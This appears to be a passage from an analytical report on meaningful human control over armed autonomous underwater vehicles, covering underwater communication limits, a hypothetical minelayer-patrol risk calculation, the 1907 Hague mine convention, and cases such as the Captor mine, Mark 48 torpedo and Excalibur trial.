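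Devitt offers a method for developing directives but does not specify the legal or ethical requirements each would have to meet. The medical comparison also has weaknesses. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive concerns other people, who have not agreed to it. Doctors usually carry out a patient's directive and may notice that the situation is not one the patient had in mind, but the craft's software would simply apply the commander's directive.

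### Changes after launch

The main reply to all of these views is that a plan can be sound when approved but wrong by the time the weapon fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the Dutch approach may have some use against targets that planners have already located, but object that it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but its officers can no longer influence what happens. They make a similar point about Himmelreich's test. A commander can claim control only if the real situation resembles the one they had in mind, and the more complicated the situation becomes, the less reason they have to believe that it does.

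Some changes can be detected from the craft, at least in principle, such as a ferry coming close to the target or the current carrying the craft out of its area. Planners can anticipate these and write them into a directive, and better sensors would help. Other changes, such as a ceasefire or the presence of prisoners on the warship, are known only to people ashore or aboard the target, and better sensors on the craft would not reveal them.

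Unless the commander can send the craft a message, the only protection against the second kind of change is to shorten the time in which it can happen. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day of some event ashore that would make the commander call off the attack. The chance is about 0.5 per cent over 12 hours and about 19 per cent over 21 days. Not every such event would lead to a wrongful sinking, since a ship must also come past and match the profile, but the longer mission still carries a much larger risk. If the craft surfaced every day for new orders, the risk that its latest orders were out of date would never exceed 1 per cent.

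This suggests that limits set before launch can sometimes replace the ability to intervene, but only on short missions against narrowly defined targets in waters the attacker knows well. They are a poor replacement on long patrols, which are the main attraction of these vehicles. The revised second premise therefore still holds for the vehicles that matter most to the argument.

### When the requirement cannot be met

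The first premise can also be challenged. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and their programmers could make them more cautious. If so, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths. But Arkin also warned of "daunting problems", such as getting software to tell targets apart well enough. Even if autonomous weapons did obey the law better on average, that would not settle who would answer for their remaining mistakes.

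Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that some maritime uses of AI cannot be brought under meaningful human control. They consider control meaningful only if an operator is significantly involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them.

The first part is hard to meet underwater, since nobody can supervise every decision without a reliable link. But Albrecht and colleagues think a reliable link wouldn't solve the problem. People use autonomous vehicles at sea because the work is dangerous, or because software may be faster and more accurate. If an expert has to check each decision, either the system waits for the expert and loses much of its advantage, or the expert hurries to keep up and approves decisions without properly checking them.

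Albrecht and colleagues also reject control that consists only of deciding when and how to use a system, because nobody then controls the decisions it makes after deployment. This seems to rule out advance control directives as a form of meaningful human control, though Devitt might reply that she set out to preserve command and responsibility. The disagreement is partly about what responsibility requires. Albrecht and colleagues believe that people must be close to the individual decisions to be responsible for them, and that meaningful human control is the only solution so far to the problem of harm for which no one is responsible.

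Their alternative depends on the use. For a cargo ship or another vehicle that raises no special ethical concerns, they would accept other forms of oversight if its operators could clearly show that it was safe. They cite European guidelines under which a system needs more extensive testing and stricter governance the less people can oversee it. A survey vehicle that spends weeks under the ice could presumably meet such a standard.

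They do not extend this to weapons. They conclude that if gaps in responsibility must be avoided there, and only meaningful human control can avoid them, then fully autonomous weapons are unwarranted. So although the paper at first seems to undermine the argument's first premise, it ends up supporting the argument.

For weapons, Albrecht and colleagues would consider at most decision support, in which software helps a person who makes the decisions, or teams in which software takes over the parts of the work that are not ethically critical. An underwater craft on this model could navigate by itself, listen for ships and work out what they probably were, but it would have to report to a person and wait for an answer before it fired. Any warship that passed while the craft was out of contact would get away, and a navy would have to accept this to keep a person making the decision.

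## Where an operator's control stops during an underwater mission

An underwater vehicle that must wait for a person's answer before it fires needs a two-way link to that person. Operators can communicate with underwater vehicles by cable, sound, light, very low frequency radio or a satellite link at the surface, but each has serious limits. Those limits largely determine the time of last contact, which is the last moment at which an operator could send a command that the vehicle would receive.

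### What each link can carry

Optical fibre carries the most data. L3Harris (2025), an American defence company, has developed a fibre guide wire for the US Navy's MK-48 torpedo. It is about as thick as 20-pound fishing line and, by the company's account, has thousands of times the bandwidth of the copper wire it replaces. France's F21 torpedo also trails a fibre. The torpedo has a range of 50 kilometres, and the crew can use the link to change its path during the run (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *F 21 Heavy Torpedo*). Light crosses 50 kilometres of glass in about a quarter of a millisecond, so the delay is negligible. But a fibre can snap, and somebody has to stay at the other end, which is practical for a torpedo run of several minutes but not for a patrol of several weeks.

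Sound is the main wireless link over any distance under water. It travels at about 1,500 metres a second. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) gives a typical data rate of a few kilobits per second over 10 kilometres, and *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) puts the range at up to 20 kilometres. Sound can go much further at lower data rates. Commercial modems described in Teledyne Marine's *Acoustic Communication* reach 4,800 bits per second, and mine-clearance teams use the company's modems to send detonation commands. The small research vehicles in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) can send only 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits per second.

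The range of an acoustic link also varies with the water. Sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, so a receiver picks up echoes along with the signal. Layers of water can also bend the sound away from the receiver. Li and colleagues describe receivers drifting in and out of partial shadow zones. A craft can therefore lose contact without moving further from its operator.

Light carries data much faster, but only over short distances. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports optical links of more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres in the best conditions, while *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) gives a few tens of metres as the usual limit in clear water. Sonardyne sells an optical modem that carries up to 10 megabits per second and works at up to 150 metres. A vehicle could use such a link to transfer its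 stored data at a docking station, but an operator on a distant ship could not use it.

Very low frequency (VLF) radio, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, can reach submerged submarines almost anywhere in the world. According to Gast's *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems* (2019), a typical transmitter has a power of 500 to 1,000 kilowatts and sends 200 bits per second, though newer equipment could exceed that rate.

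Estimates of how deep the signal reaches vary. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives a few tens of metres in its explainer *Vigil finale* (2021). Singh and Pal, in *Submarine Communications*, give 8 to 10 metres, and Li and colleagues give a few metres at 10 kilohertz. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the signal fades gradually and the usable depth depends on the frequency, the transmitter and the receiver. In seawater with a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, a 10-kilohertz wave loses about 63 per cent of its strength every 2.5 metres, so about 2 per cent remains at 10 metres and about 0.005 per cent at 25 metres. Extremely low frequency radio reaches about 100 metres but carries even less data.

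An underwater vehicle cannot carry a transmitter of several hundred kilowatts, so it can receive VLF signals but not send them. A commander ashore can send an order but gets no confirmation that the vehicle has received it.

At the surface, a craft can send and receive messages by satellite. A short message reaches the shore in seconds, but the craft may have spent hours under water before sending it. Surfacing also exposes the craft, and Ofcom notes that submarines may avoid it for that reason.

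| Link | Range | Data rate | Delay | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | Tens of kilometres | Very high | Negligible | Ties the craft to a ship or submarine |
| Sound | Usually up to about 20 km, further at low rates | Tens to thousands of bits per second | 0.67 seconds per km, each way | Echoes and noise, and others can hear it |
| Light | Tens of metres, sometimes over 100 | Millions of bits per second or more | Negligible | Needs clear water |
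| VLF radio | Worldwide, to a depth of metres or tens of metres | About 200 bits per second | Well under a second, plus sending time | Only towards the craft |
| Satellite | Worldwide | Higher than sound over long distances | Seconds, after waiting for the craft to surface | Exposes the craft |

### A question and answer over 15 kilometres

If an operator is 15 kilometres from a torpedo and can reach it only by sound, a message from the torpedo takes ten seconds to arrive and the reply takes another ten. At 55 knots, or about 28 metres a second, the torpedo travels about 570 metres in that time. That speed is realistic, since the F21 can exceed 50 knots and Forces News reports a top speed of 80 knots for Britain's Spearfish. Both torpedoes have a fibre link to the operator, so the delay would affect them only if the fibre broke.

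Twenty seconds is the minimum, because it leaves no time for the operator to think or for either side to repeat a message. If the operator needs 30 seconds to decide, the torpedo covers about 1.4 kilometres before the answer arrives. If the operator already knows that the attack must stop, the order only has to travel one way, which takes ten seconds, and the torpedo covers about 280 metres in that time.

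The amount of data matters as well as the distance. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) fits a new mission for a small AUV into 100 bits by letting the operator choose from a list of search patterns and set values such as speed and depth. Even at 60 bits per second, that takes less than two seconds to send. A 100-kilobyte photograph of a possible target would take nearly three minutes at 4,800 bits per second and almost four hours at 60. So an operator may be able to stop an attack over an acoustic link that is far too slow to show whether the attack is justified.

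### Choosing to stay silent

A navy may also choose not to use a working link. A craft that does not communicate is harder to find, and an enemy has fewer chances to jam its signals or take control of it. But the navy then cannot update the craft's mission, check its condition or track it. UNIDIR considers all three crucial for complying with the law of war and for holding people accountable. It concludes that the ability to operate without communication is both the greatest strategic attraction of these craft and the greatest cause for concern.

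Better modems will not necessarily give operators more control, because a navy that buys a faster acoustic link may use it during exercises and switch it off in war.

However, concealment mainly requires the craft not to transmit. It could still receive a recall order by VLF radio, and because the broadcast covers much of the world, the order would not reveal the craft's position. To receive it, the craft would have to stay shallow or trail an antenna, and a small craft might not have room for the equipment. The order would also need a secure code to prevent an enemy from faking it. Despite these difficulties, a navy with good reasons for keeping its craft silent would still need a separate reason for making it impossible to recall.

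### An armed patrol from design to disposal

Suppose a navy wants to sink an enemy minelayer as it returns to its home port. It plans to send a craft with one warhead to wait outside the port for up to ten days and attack when its software recognises the minelayer's engines. The craft moves at 4 knots and can classify ships up to 5 nautical miles away. About 20 ships a day use the port. All the figures for this mission are invented.

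Engineers can change anything about the craft while they are designing it, but they do not know which port or war it will be used in. They decide whether it has a receiver for recall orders and whether its software can disarm the warhead once it is armed. If they leave out either feature, no commander can add it once the craft is at sea.

Analysts then make the target profile from recordings of the minelayer. In tests, the software recognises the minelayer 95 per cent of the time and mistakes 2 per cent of other ships for it. The analysts can make the matching stricter or reject the profile, but they may not know that a shipyard has changed the minelayer's propeller since the recordings were made. UNIDIR also expects the growing number of vessels to make signature catalogues harder to keep up to date, especially in craft that are already deployed and out of contact.

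The officers who write the mission plan choose where and when the craft may attack, and this affects its accuracy at least as much as the software does. If 200 ships pass over ten days, including one minelayer, and the software has a 95 per cent chance of matching the minelayer and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly matching each other ship, it will make an average of 0.95 correct matches and 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 wrong ones. Only about 19 per cent of its matches will be right.

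The craft has one warhead, so it will attack the first match. If the ships pass in random order and the attack succeeds, it has about a 23 per cent chance of sinking the minelayer and a 77 per cent chance of sinking another ship.

Suppose intelligence officers expect the minelayer to return during a 12-hour period, and the plan lets the craft attack only then. Ten ships will pass, including the minelayer, and about 84 per cent of matches will be right. The chance of sinking the wrong ship falls to about 9 per cent, although the software and warhead are the same.

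These calculations assume that each ship passes once, that the software is equally likely to mistake any of the other ships, and that its errors are independent. They also assume that the software performs as well at sea as it did in the tests, which is optimistic. If one ferry sounds like the minelayer and passes twice a day, the real risk could be much higher.

A time limit also depends on accurate intelligence. If the minelayer does not come during those 12 hours and ten other ships do, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that the craft will attack one of them. Stricter matching is another option. If it cut false alarms to 0.2 per cent but missed the minelayer 30 per cent of the time, about 64 per cent of matches among the 200 ships would be right.

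At launch, the crew can inspect the craft, delay it or cancel the mission. They can still reach it by sound for a while afterwards, since it takes about two hours to travel 15 kilometres at 4 knots. The operator of the research fleet with the slow modems already monitors each vehicle through a fixed acoustic beacon and can send a command to abort.

The operator last has contact with the craft two days later, when it surfaces at six in the morning. The operator learns its position and condition, and can change its orders or call it home. The operator also has a report that an aircraft saw the minelayer at midnight. At 15 knots, the ship could have travelled 90 nautical miles since then. If it was in open water and could go in any direction, the ship may be anywhere in a circle of about 25,400 square nautical miles. The craft can classify ships in about 79 of those square miles, or 0.3 per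 cent. After another six hours, the circle would be four times as large.

The plan is to wait outside the port because a coastline or a known destination would narrow the search considerably. Information about the ship's position loses most of its value within hours, but a recording of its engines may stay useful for months. A report that the war is still on can be accurate for a year and then suddenly become false.

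An operator may not realise at the time that a contact with the vehicle is the last one. Suppose the vehicle is due to surface again the next day, but a fault keeps it underwater. Its last chance to receive new orders has already passed, and the operator finds out only when the expected signal does not come.

The craft's estimate of its own position also becomes less reliable. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so the craft may have to calculate its position from its speed and heading. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that small errors in this calculation accumulate. An error of 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled would put the estimate out by nearly 5 nautical miles after ten days at 4 knots. The craft could then attack outside its permitted area while its software recorded it as inside. Planners can leave a wide margin around the area, or have the craft compare the seabed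 with a stored map if the seabed has enough distinctive features.

Five days after last contact, the craft detects a ship and its software identifies it as the target minelayer. Nobody ashore knows this, but the operator may know that another submarine sank the minelayer the day before, so any match must be a mistake. The operator would stop the attack, but has no way to send the order.

During the attack, only the instructions already on board can prevent the explosion. The target's crew could try to surrender, but UNIDIR considers it a significant technical challenge to build sensors that would recognise the various ways a ship can signal surrender. People ashore may first learn of the attack from a distress call or a news report. UNIDIR warns that an accidental attack after the war has ended could lead to retaliation and a wider conflict.

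If no ship matches the profile within ten days, a timer makes the warhead safe and the craft sinks to the seabed. The timer needs no contact with the commander, but the commander gets no evidence that it has worked and would be sensible to keep treating the area as dangerous.

### Two hypothetical vehicles, one of them armed

*Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) describes a similar mission, though without the calculations, in an imagined conflict between two countries, Southland and Northland. A small AUV must cross an archipelago with busy shipping lanes, fishing grounds, a demilitarised zone and a neutral neighbour, and spend three weeks without human interaction. In one version it is unarmed, records the ships using a Northland harbour and brings the information home. In the other it is armed, waits at the edge of the territorial waters outside the harbour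 and attacks designated ships.

The armed and unarmed vehicles must follow much the same rules of navigation. They need to know where they are to respect territorial waters and the demilitarised zone, and they must avoid collisions and fishing nets. If a navigation fault takes the unarmed vehicle to the wrong harbour, it returns with useless information, but the armed one may attack the wrong ship.

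The armed vehicle also has to distinguish lawful targets from other ships and avoid excessive civilian harm. Tärnholm and Liwång report the view that distinction may be easier at sea than on land, because there are fewer civilians and sonar is good at telling military from civilian vessels. They add that short sensor range and the lack of communication limit what the vehicle can find out. Their scenario is also much more crowded than the open ocean.

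Tärnholm and Liwång compare the armed vehicle with a torpedo. A torpedo attack may be irreversible after launch, but people decide on it and consider the consequences beforehand. The vehicle may select a target from information it gathers after launch. They conclude that a long interval between launch and the use of force could reduce people's ability to abort and make such a vehicle more controversial than weapons that act sooner. In their view, commanders exercise control through the decisions that lead up to a launch as well as through a live link, and the organisation must be able to trace each of those decisions to a person.

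Tärnholm and Liwång's most debatable argument is that legal and ethical discussion concentrates on extreme but unlikely outcomes, and that this creates resistance to vehicles whose ordinary benefits may be considerable. They want armed forces to build trust by using unarmed vehicles first. This is good advice, because a navy could have an unarmed craft record which ships it would have attacked, then check how many were lawful targets. But their study gives no probabilities for the outcomes it calls unlikely. In crowded water, as the minelayer example shows, sinking the wrong ship can be the most likely result even with software that performs well in tests.

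After its mission, the armed vehicle in the study is supposed to report whether it succeeded. If it can send that report, it could presumably also have contacted someone before the attack, though at a greater risk of discovery. So the lack of a human decision during those three weeks is partly due to the mission plan, not only to the difficulty of communicating underwater.

### Ways to restore a human decision

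Designers can bring a person back into the decision to attack, or at least limit the time between the last human decision and the attack. Each method would make the minelayer patrol more expensive or less likely to succeed.

| Design | What a person can decide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing for approval | Whether to allow attacks until the next surfacing, or whether to attack a particular ship | Exposure, staff time and missed targets |
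| Relay buoy | Whether to attack a particular ship, within minutes | An enemy may find the buoy or hear the craft |
| Expiry time | How long an order lasts, decided in advance | A shorter patrol |
| Abort as the default | Whether to attack, with silence meaning no | Lost messages and jamming prevent lawful attacks |

*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes civilian gliders that surface every few hours and float for five to ten minutes while they send data and receive instructions. If bad weather makes several transfers fail in a row, the glider follows the last instructions it received, which may be well out of date. Pilots cannot watch every surfacing for months on end, yet piloting accounts for about 18 per cent of a campaign's costs.

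If the armed craft surfaced every six hours for ten minutes, it would come up 40 times in ten days and spend nearly seven hours at the surface near an enemy port. It could shorten that time by raising only an antenna and sending less data than a scientific glider. If every transfer worked, its orders would never be much more than six hours old. But each time it surfaced, the operator would be approving any attack in the next six hours without having seen the ship.

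To get approval for a particular ship, the craft would have to surface after finding a match. A ship at 15 knots travels 2.5 nautical miles in ten minutes, and a 4-knot craft could not catch up. The craft would have to detect the ship early, carry a faster weapon or let the ship go.

Darvariu and colleagues reduced pilots' work by having software plan a glider's next dive each time it surfaced. They tested this in two North Sea deployments totalling about three months and about 1,000 kilometres. Software can reasonably choose a glider's route, but software that answered an armed craft's requests for permission to attack would remove the human decision that surfacing was supposed to provide.

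A relay buoy lets the craft stay submerged by receiving sound from below and passing the message on by radio. Some such conversion is unavoidable because the radio frequencies normally used for communication penetrate only a few centimetres of water, as *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) explains. Relays can also increase the data rate. Li and colleagues calculate that a single acoustic link over 100 kilometres has about 1 kilohertz of bandwidth, while ten links of 10 kilometres have about 10 kilohertz.

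If the buoy is 10 kilometres from the craft, sound takes about 7 seconds to travel each way. A 10-kilobyte sonar recording takes about 17 seconds to send at 4,800 bits per second. Allowing 30 seconds in each direction for the satellite and a minute for the operator, the exchange takes about two and a half minutes. In that time the target moves about 0.6 nautical miles, which is much more manageable than 2.5 nautical miles.

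The buoy has to stay near the patrol area, where an enemy could find it, jam it or use it as a warning that a craft is nearby. The craft also has to make noise to send a query. It is also unclear how reliable such buoys would be in rough seas. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* found almost no systematic research on how the conversion at the surface affects delay and reliability.

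Magnetic signals may eventually replace sound for sending orders from the buoy to the craft. Abdullah and colleagues cite an antenna that carried up to 36 kilobits per second over 730 metres, and they designed their small AUV to receive orders through it. But their evidence for changing missions this way comes mainly from simulations and a water tank, and the antenna's range would require the buoy to be very close to the craft.

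An expiry time is the simplest of these measures because it needs no communication link. If the warhead becomes safe 12 hours after last contact, the vehicle cannot attack based on a human decision more than 12 hours old. UNIDIR cites a 1907 convention that requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour. The treaty counts that hour from when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. Loss of control also seems a better starting point than launch for an underwater vehicle, since an operator may keep control for some time after launch.

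For the minelayer mission, a 12-hour limit would remove most of the ten-day patrol unless the craft surfaced to renew its permission. The limit would stop an old decision from lasting indefinitely, but it would not require anyone to make a new decision about the target. Whether such limits count as human control is disputed.

The last design makes abort the default, so the craft attacks only if it receives approval in time. To receive that approval, it must use a buoy or surface regularly. A glider does the opposite when it continues with old instructions. SPURV was closer to this design because it stopped its motor if the tracking signal disappeared.

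If a vehicle must ask an operator to approve each attack, a poor link will prevent some attacks that the operator would have approved. Suppose each message has an 80 per cent chance of arriving. The request and the approval must both get through, so the exchange succeeds 64 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of those attacks do not happen. Three attempts would raise the success rate to about 95 per cent if the failures were independent, but they often are not, because the same storm or jammer can block all three.

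A veto over the same link would also work only 64 per cent of the time, because the craft's warning and the operator's veto must both arrive. Even if the operator recognised every mistake, 36 per cent of the mistaken attacks would still go ahead.

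## Mines, torpedoes and armed underwater vehicles tested against the definitions

The same four questions apply to mines, torpedoes and armed underwater vehicles: whether the device meets the US Navy's definition of a UUV, who or what selects its target, whether anyone can recall it, and whether it is an autonomous weapon under the US and Red Cross definitions. Contact mines are a good first test because navies used them long before anyone argued about autonomous weapons. A contact mine has no communications link, so nobody can approve or veto its attack once a crew has laid it. It explodes when a hull strikes it.

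### Contact mines and the 1907 convention

A contact mine is not a UUV because it cannot propel itself. Its owners choose where to lay it, but UNIDIR points out that no human then controls its location, when it detonates or which vessel sets it off. The owners may sweep the mine later, but they cannot cancel a detonation.

The Red Cross has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The American definition is harder to apply because it depends on what "select" means. A contact mine cannot tell ships apart, so one could argue that it does not select its targets. On that reading, a mine that sinks ferries and warships indiscriminately falls outside the definition, but adding a sensor that made it ignore ferries would bring it inside. The alternative is to say that a weapon selects its target whenever the weapon, rather than a person, determines which ship it hits. This avoids the odd result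 but stretches the ordinary meaning of "select". The Pentagon has had little need to decide between these readings because its directive excludes mines.

The main treaty on contact mines is much older than these terms. States signed Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907, and it entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the treaty record in *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Loose mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had kept sinking ships after the fighting ended.

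In the text that the US State Department publishes, Article 1 bans states from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of the crew losing control of them. It also bans laying anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose and using torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing.

UNIDIR summarises the one-hour rule as running from deployment, but under the treaty the hour starts when the crew loses control of the mine. Suppose a crew trails a floating mine behind a boat for three hours, able to haul it in at any time, and then cuts the line. Under the treaty, the mine must be harmless within an hour of the cut. If the hour ran from deployment, the mine would have to be harmless after the first hour, while the crew still held the line. The difference rarely matters for a drifting mine, because most crews lose control of it as it goes over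 the side, but it would matter for a vehicle that remains in communication with its operators after launch.

The one-hour rule also limits where a loose mine can do harm. In a 2-knot current, a mine that meets the rule drifts about 2 nautical miles before it becomes harmless.

The treaty sets no fixed time limit for mines that stay at anchor, but Article 3 commits states to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the mines, they must give notice of the danger zones. Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. This protection is weak because a navy can nearly always cite another purpose.

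Homing torpedoes have made the rule about missing harder to interpret. The US Navy describes the Mark 48, its standard heavyweight torpedo, as able to attack again if it misses. If the first pass counts as a miss, the second attack breaks the rule. It seems more natural to say that a torpedo has missed only once its run is over, because the danger to shipping comes from a live warhead that is no longer aimed at a target.

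*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, explains that the convention applies only to automatic contact mines and so excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. It adds that the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, partly because it binds the parties only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

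The treaty regulates whether a mine stays in place, whether someone still controls it, and how long it stays dangerous after control ends. It does not require a person to choose the ship the mine sinks. These tests do not depend on how the weapon recognises its target, so much the same tests could apply to an armed underwater vehicle, although the treaty does not cover one.

### The Captor mine

The Mark 60 Captor is a moored mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a sound matching one of its stored signatures. Like a contact mine, the moored Captor is not a UUV. But the torpedo it releases propels itself, works underwater and follows preloaded instructions, so it meets the US Navy's definition of a UUV.

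People choose the Captor's target signatures and location, and its software chooses the vessel. UNIDIR notes that nobody updates the signatures after deployment, and it describes no way to call off an attack. The Captor is a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon than the contact mine because it distinguishes between vessels, picks one and attacks it without further intervention. It therefore fits both the American and Red Cross definitions.

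Even so, the Captor caused little alarm. UNIDIR asks whether its limited mobility is one reason. This is plausible, since a moored weapon's owners know where it is, can keep their own ships away and can warn others. Mobility has also caused concern before, as the 1907 rules are far stricter about drifting mines than about moored ones.

But immobility can't be the whole explanation, because the Aegis air-defence system also fires at whatever matches its stored signatures, and warships carry it around the world. Aegis has a crew beside it who can switch it off, while the Captor has no crew but stays in one place. A vehicle that patrols alone for weeks has neither safeguard.

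The Captor probably also drew less attention because it was designed to attack submarines, which hardly ever carry civilians. A false match could still have killed a friendly crew, but it was unlikely to hit a civilian vessel. The same mechanism with a profile for surface warships would have put many more civilians at risk, and it might have attracted more attention even if it never moved.

### A torpedo before and after its wire breaks

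The Royal Navy (2021) says a fibre-optic link to the parent submarine is meant to make its upgraded Spearfish torpedo more accurate. The Mark 48 can use either wire guidance or acoustic homing, according to The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026).

Suppose a submarine's crew identify an enemy frigate 20 nautical miles away and fire a Mark 48 torpedo at it. New Atlas' *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* gives the torpedo a top speed of 55 knots and a range of up to 32 nautical miles, so it would take about 22 minutes to reach the frigate. While its guidance wire holds, the crew can correct its course or turn it away. Because they chose the target and can call off the attack, the torpedo is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. It is usually a UUV, unless the crew steer it the whole way.

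When the wire breaks, the torpedo continues on its own sonar. It is now more clearly a UUV, and nobody can recall it. The crew's choice of target may still determine what it hits, depending partly on when the wire broke. If the torpedo was 2 nautical miles from the frigate, it arrives about two minutes later, and a ship moving at 15 knots has covered half a nautical mile. If the wire broke at launch, the same ship, or any ferry in the area, could have moved 5.5 nautical miles by the time the torpedo arrives.

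Under the American directive, a homing torpedo is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A crew firing across empty ocean could be fairly confident of this even if the torpedo's guidance wire broke early. In a busy strait, the crew could be confident only if they were relying on the wire to correct mistakes, and the wire might break. If the crew selected a frigate and the seeker locked on to a ferry instead, that error alone would not make the torpedo an autonomous weapon, because the crew had still selected the intended target.

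A torpedo can also be an autonomous weapon while its wire is intact. Suppose the crew know only that enemy ships are using a channel, and they send a torpedo to search it and attack the first warship it recognises. They monitor the torpedo over the fibre-optic wire and can stop it. Because software chooses the ship, the torpedo is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the American definition. If the wire then breaks, the crew can no longer stop the torpedo, but it was already autonomous because software was selecting its target.

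A crewed American submarine sank the Iranian warship IRIS Dena with a Mark 48 torpedo in March 2026, according to UNIAN's *Британський підводний дрон запустив смертоносну торпеду Mark 48*, which relays a Forbes report. Six months later, an uncrewed submarine launched the same type of torpedo.

### Excalibur's torpedo launch

Excalibur is a British experimental submarine that is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. The UK government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* gives its official classification as "Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicle". The Royal Navy (2025) unveiled it in May 2025 with plans for two years of sea trials, and described it as a demonstrator that would not perform operational duties.

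In July 2025, operators at a remote centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port of Plymouth, controlled Excalibur in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) presents this as a successful test of communicating with the vehicle while it was submerged. A satellite link to Australia adds at most a second or so of delay. Getting a signal through the last stretch of seawater is harder, and the published account doesn't explain how this was done, how deep the vehicle was or how long a command took. The Maritime Executive could not establish what technology the operators used or how much they could learn about the vehicle's surroundings.

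"Controlled" is also vague. Excalibur would clearly fit the US Navy's definition of a UUV if an operator sent it a new waypoint every hour, but not if the operator steered it continuously. Udinmwen (2026), in *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*, says Excalibur is designed for both autonomous and remotely controlled operation, so it can presumably move in and out of the definition during a single voyage.

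On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submersible Excalibur launched a Mark 48 torpedo at a test range off north-west Scotland. The trial was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) reports that the 19-foot torpedo was too long for the vehicle's payload bay and that, in the video, it appears to have been in a cradle under the hull. New Atlas reports that the project took seven months from approval to completion.

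*British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the British government called the launch a "live firing", but the US Navy specified that the weapon was an exercise torpedo. The launch tested whether Excalibur could carry and release the weapon. According to the American announcement, it validated the "mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of an American weapon on an allied vessel. That is an engineering achievement, but it provides no evidence that Excalibur could find or recognise an enemy.

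Nothing public shows who would authorise an attack from an armed vehicle of this kind. The Maritime Executive describes the torpedo as "fired remotely", which suggests that a person sent the command during the trial. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that Excalibur carried a specialist management system to "fire and control" the torpedo. The system might only relay a person's order, or it might do considerably more. Even if a person gave the order in the September trial, a navy could arrange this differently in a war.

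The wire connects the torpedo to a person on a crewed submarine, but on Excalibur it would connect it to a computer. If that computer relayed sonar data to an operator ashore and passed back corrections, a person could still guide the torpedo, though only as fast as the slowest link allowed. If the computer made the corrections itself, the torpedo would have a guidance link but no operator, because the American directive defines an operator as a person.

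When a vehicle carries a homing torpedo, software can also choose the target in two stages. The vehicle's software might select a contact to attack, and the torpedo's seeker might then select which of several ships in the area to hit. Requiring a person to approve the launch would put the first choice under human control. To control the second as well, the person would need to approve an attack on a particular ship shortly before launch.

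Excalibur has an unusually accurate atomic clock, which, according to The Maritime Executive, lets it navigate precisely for much longer without outside signals. This would help an armed vehicle stay inside its permitted area on a long covert mission. It would also make it easier for a navy to leave the vehicle out of contact, and the navy may then be unable to signal to it that the war has ended.

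### Dive-XL and Orca

Project CUTLASS, the next stage of the AUKUS work, will use Dive-XL, a large vehicle built by the American company Anduril. UNIAN reports that it has a range of more than 2,000 miles and can carry several kinds of heavy payload. Australia is developing a military version called Ghost Shark, according to Interia's *To pierwszy taki test*.

Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that CUTLASS will cover "command and control architectures" and "tactical employment scenarios". One of those headings would presumably include who may order an attack and how the order reaches the vehicle. The partners have shown that a crewless vehicle can launch a heavyweight torpedo, but they have not yet published any account of who will decide to use it. This sequence is normal in engineering, since there is little point in designing a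 chain of command for a weapon that can't be launched. But without that account, it is unknown whether Dive-XL, the UUV in the trial, is an autonomous weapon.

Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, is much larger than Dive-XL. The Navy has planned to use it to lay mines covertly, including the Hammerhead, which would wait on a mooring and release an anti-submarine torpedo, much as the Captor did. Orca meets the UUV definition, but in this role it would not have to select or attack anything. It could travel to a spot chosen by officers, leave its mines and return to port months before one of them sank a submarine. The mines would be the autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive would exempt them from review.

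Using a crewless minelayer can make it harder to give notice of a minefield, because a belligerent can do so only if it knows where the mines are. With the navigation error assumed earlier for the imaginary patrol, 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle that had gone 1,000 nautical miles without a satellite fix would be about 5 nautical miles from its calculated position. It might lay its mines outside the announced zone, with no crew aboard to notice the error.

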